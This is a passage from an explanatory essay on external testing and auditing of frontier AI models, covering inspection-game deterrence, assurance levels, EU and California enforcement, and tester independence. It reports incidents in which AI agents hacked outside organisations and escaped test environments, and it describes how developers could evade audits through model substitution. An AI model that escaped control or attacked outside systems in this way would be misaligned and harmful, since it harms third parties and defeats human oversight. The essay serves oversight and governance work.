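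A tester also wants to discourage developers from cheating in the first place. Researchers study this problem with a model called the inspection game. Suppose a developer gains *g* if it defects, for instance by adding abilities after the test without declaring them. The tester inspects a share *q* of releases, each inspection detects a defection with probability *p*, and detection costs the developer *c*. On average, defecting is worth *g* − *qpc*, so honesty pays only if

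*q* > *g*/(*pc*)

In an invented example, an undeclared change is worth $2 million to a developer because it avoids a second test and a delayed launch. Inspections catch half of such changes, and a developer that is caught loses $20 million in contracts and repairs. To make undeclared changes unprofitable, the tester must inspect more than 2/(0.5 × 20), or 20%, of releases. It must also choose them unpredictably, or the developer will make undeclared changes only in the releases it expects to go uninspected.

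*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on 2002 work by Avenhaus and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to companies that hold personal data. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book recommends automated checks and closer attention to the controls most likely to fail, rather than more auditors. A model tester could likewise concentrate on the parts of a configuration that a developer has most reason to change, such as the filters.

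In practice, the developer also influences *p*, because it decides how large a change to make. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies whether companies properly remove data from trained models, and treats the chance of detection as depending on both how intensive the audit is and how fully the company complies. A developer that diverts 1% of its replies to another model probably gains less than one that diverts half, but it is much harder to catch. The tester has to inspect often enough to deter the defection with the highest ratio of gain to risk.

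Larger penalties may not reduce defection if the tester also weighs the cost of each inspection. Suppose an inspection costs the tester $300,000 and catching a defection is worth $6 million to it. Inspecting is worthwhile only if developers defect on at least 0.3/(0.5 × 6), or 10%, of releases. In equilibrium, developers defect that often and the tester inspects 20% of releases. If the penalty doubles to $40 million, the tester can halve its inspections, but developers still defect on 10% of releases. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that later research has debated whether it holds in games with repeated rounds or more players. A tester can avoid it by committing in advance to inspect slightly more than 20% of releases, even in years when it finds nothing.

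A more basic problem with *c* in a voluntary regime is that the developer can leave to avoid a large penalty. The tester might threaten stricter testing that would delay the developer's later launches and cost it $20 million. But if leaving would cost it only $3 million in bad publicity, $3 million is the most it can lose. The required inspection rate becomes 2/(0.5 × 3), or 133%, so even inspecting every release wouldn't deter it from defecting. Better detection could still make honesty more profitable than defecting, if the tester inspected every release and caught more than two-thirds of defections.

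The $3 million limit applies only to costs that a developer avoids by leaving the regime. A developer can still lose customers or face lawsuits after it leaves.

### Strict checks or wide participation

The case for being gentle with developers is that a tester can raise its standards later, but will lose its access and learn nothing if it insists on strict checks too early. METR's early-2026 pilot illustrates this approach. With no established template to follow, METR accepted terms that included a silent exit, and four companies shared their most capable internal models. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

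A reader commenting on METR's summary of the pilot makes the opposing case: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." On this view, a developer gains credibility by taking part while controlling what the tester can find, and the public becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone making a false statement. An auditor may correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere. The finding misleads people when they take it to cover the whole company.

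The disagreement depends partly on whether developers would really leave. METR's recent experience suggests that they tolerate more than advocates of the gentle approach assume. The four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report, and Anthropic later let METR staff work inside the company for eleven weeks. But if a company had refused such terms, the refusal might not have become public, so the known cases probably make developers look more willing than they are.

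The value of a limited test also depends on how people interpret it. A weak test may be worse than none if customers and officials see any outside test as a pass, but it does much less harm if they know exactly what it covered. This is a good reason to let developers choose light tests but prevent them from advertising these as thorough.

### Assurance levels, customers and insurers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

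| Level | Length and cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
| **AAL-2** | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting, and some differences between the audited and deployed models | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment |
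| **AAL-3** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors check that the deployed model is the one they examined, using statistical signatures like those used in the output tests. These auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so an AAL-2 audit would catch a crude substitution but might miss a developer that recognises the checks.

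Nobody can yet deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4, the levels that can deal with deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Both need tools such as compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips in order to find undisclosed training runs.

An assurance level doesn't make developers submit to audits, but customers could by refusing to buy unaudited models, and governments could by requiring audits in health and defence contracts. This would change the inspection game, because a developer that left the regime would also lose those sales. In the invented example, a developer risking $20 million of contracts could no longer limit its loss to $3 million by leaving.

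Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more for unaudited models or refusing to cover them. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI, while others offer special policies. The researchers want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, since businesses that know they are uninsured have more reason to ask for audits. They expect insurance to work better for ordinary operational risks than for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

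Commercial pressure also has little effect on some developers. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, doesn't prioritise releasing products, so it has few customers to lose. Customers who require testing achieve little if they accept any test, because a developer could then choose the least demanding auditor.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union can now make developers cooperate. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, gained powers much like the graded response above, but with legal force. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists powers to request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and demand access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*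 (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The likelihood of enforcement matters as much as the maximum fine. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of $900 million. If detection always led to that fine, the tester in the invented example could deter a $2 million defection by inspecting fewer than one release in 200. But if regulators imposed it in only one of every 50 detected cases, the expected fine would be $18 million, and the tester would again have to inspect about 22% of releases.

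So far, the known enforcement consists mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

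The first difficult cases are the incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a further round of questions to the two companies in November about how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies changed in their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go beyond information requests, up to fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their computing use and test results, because the Act's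 most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint that outsiders could put together entirely from public documents. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges at least three violations.

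OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy, and says the May document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control. The missing tiers are easy to confirm, but whether leaving them out broke the law is a legal question.

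A $1 million penalty would also be too small to deter the $2 million defection in the invented example, even if detection were certain. Because developers write their own frameworks, they also have a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

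California has taken its most forceful action under older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested and monitored its models before its agents attacked Hugging Face. No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

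Even when a developer can refuse a test, the law may still bar it from misleading people about its safety. If courts accept claims like Bonta's, a developer could face penalties for a misleading statement about a test even after leaving the testing regime.

It also shows how hard it can be to get records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Still, he says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A voluntary tester that asks for similar records has no power to subpoena them.

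### Whether the tester would report a breach

Deterrence also depends on whether the tester is willing to publish what it finds. If it publishes only half the breaches it detects, it has to inspect twice as many releases for the same deterrent effect, which in the original example means 40% instead of 20%.

The tester's silence also becomes less reassuring. Say there is a 5% chance of a substitution and the tester would detect it 90% of the time. If the tester always reports what it detects, silence after an inspection lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it reports only one detected substitution in five, silence lowers it only to about 4%.

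Outsiders have reason to wonder how CAISSI, the American institute, would behave. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think closer ties could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

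The two former officials spoke anonymously, but other reporting is consistent with their account. In October, Reuters cited a report that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

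Cairncross's office has other interests in testing. Politico had named it as the source of the request to test new models before AISI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the office declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. If CAISSI found that a developer had broken the framework's terms, officials from this office might have a say in whether the finding was disclosed.

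None of this shows that the White House has suppressed a finding. CAISSI had already stopped publishing its reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why, and the informal reporting arrangement seems to be more recent. But a government that wants American AI companies to succeed has a motive to learn of an embarrassing result and to keep it quiet, so CAISSI might report a breach to officials promptly and never tell the public.

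The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, also belongs to the executive branch, but it publishes its crash-test data. A tester inside government can therefore be useful to the public if it publishes results routinely, because officials would have to interrupt the normal process to hide a result.

Private testers have a similar problem, because they need developers' goodwill for their next test. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, finding ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove that body's board, so that no single government controls it.

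Before it knows the result, a tester could also publicly commit to publishing a short note within 30 days of every inspection, even if it can reveal only that the inspection took place and whether the models matched. With the developer's consent, it could give its stored answers to a second tester with a different government or funder. If the first tester kept quiet about a mismatch, the second could find it by buying ordinary access to the released model.
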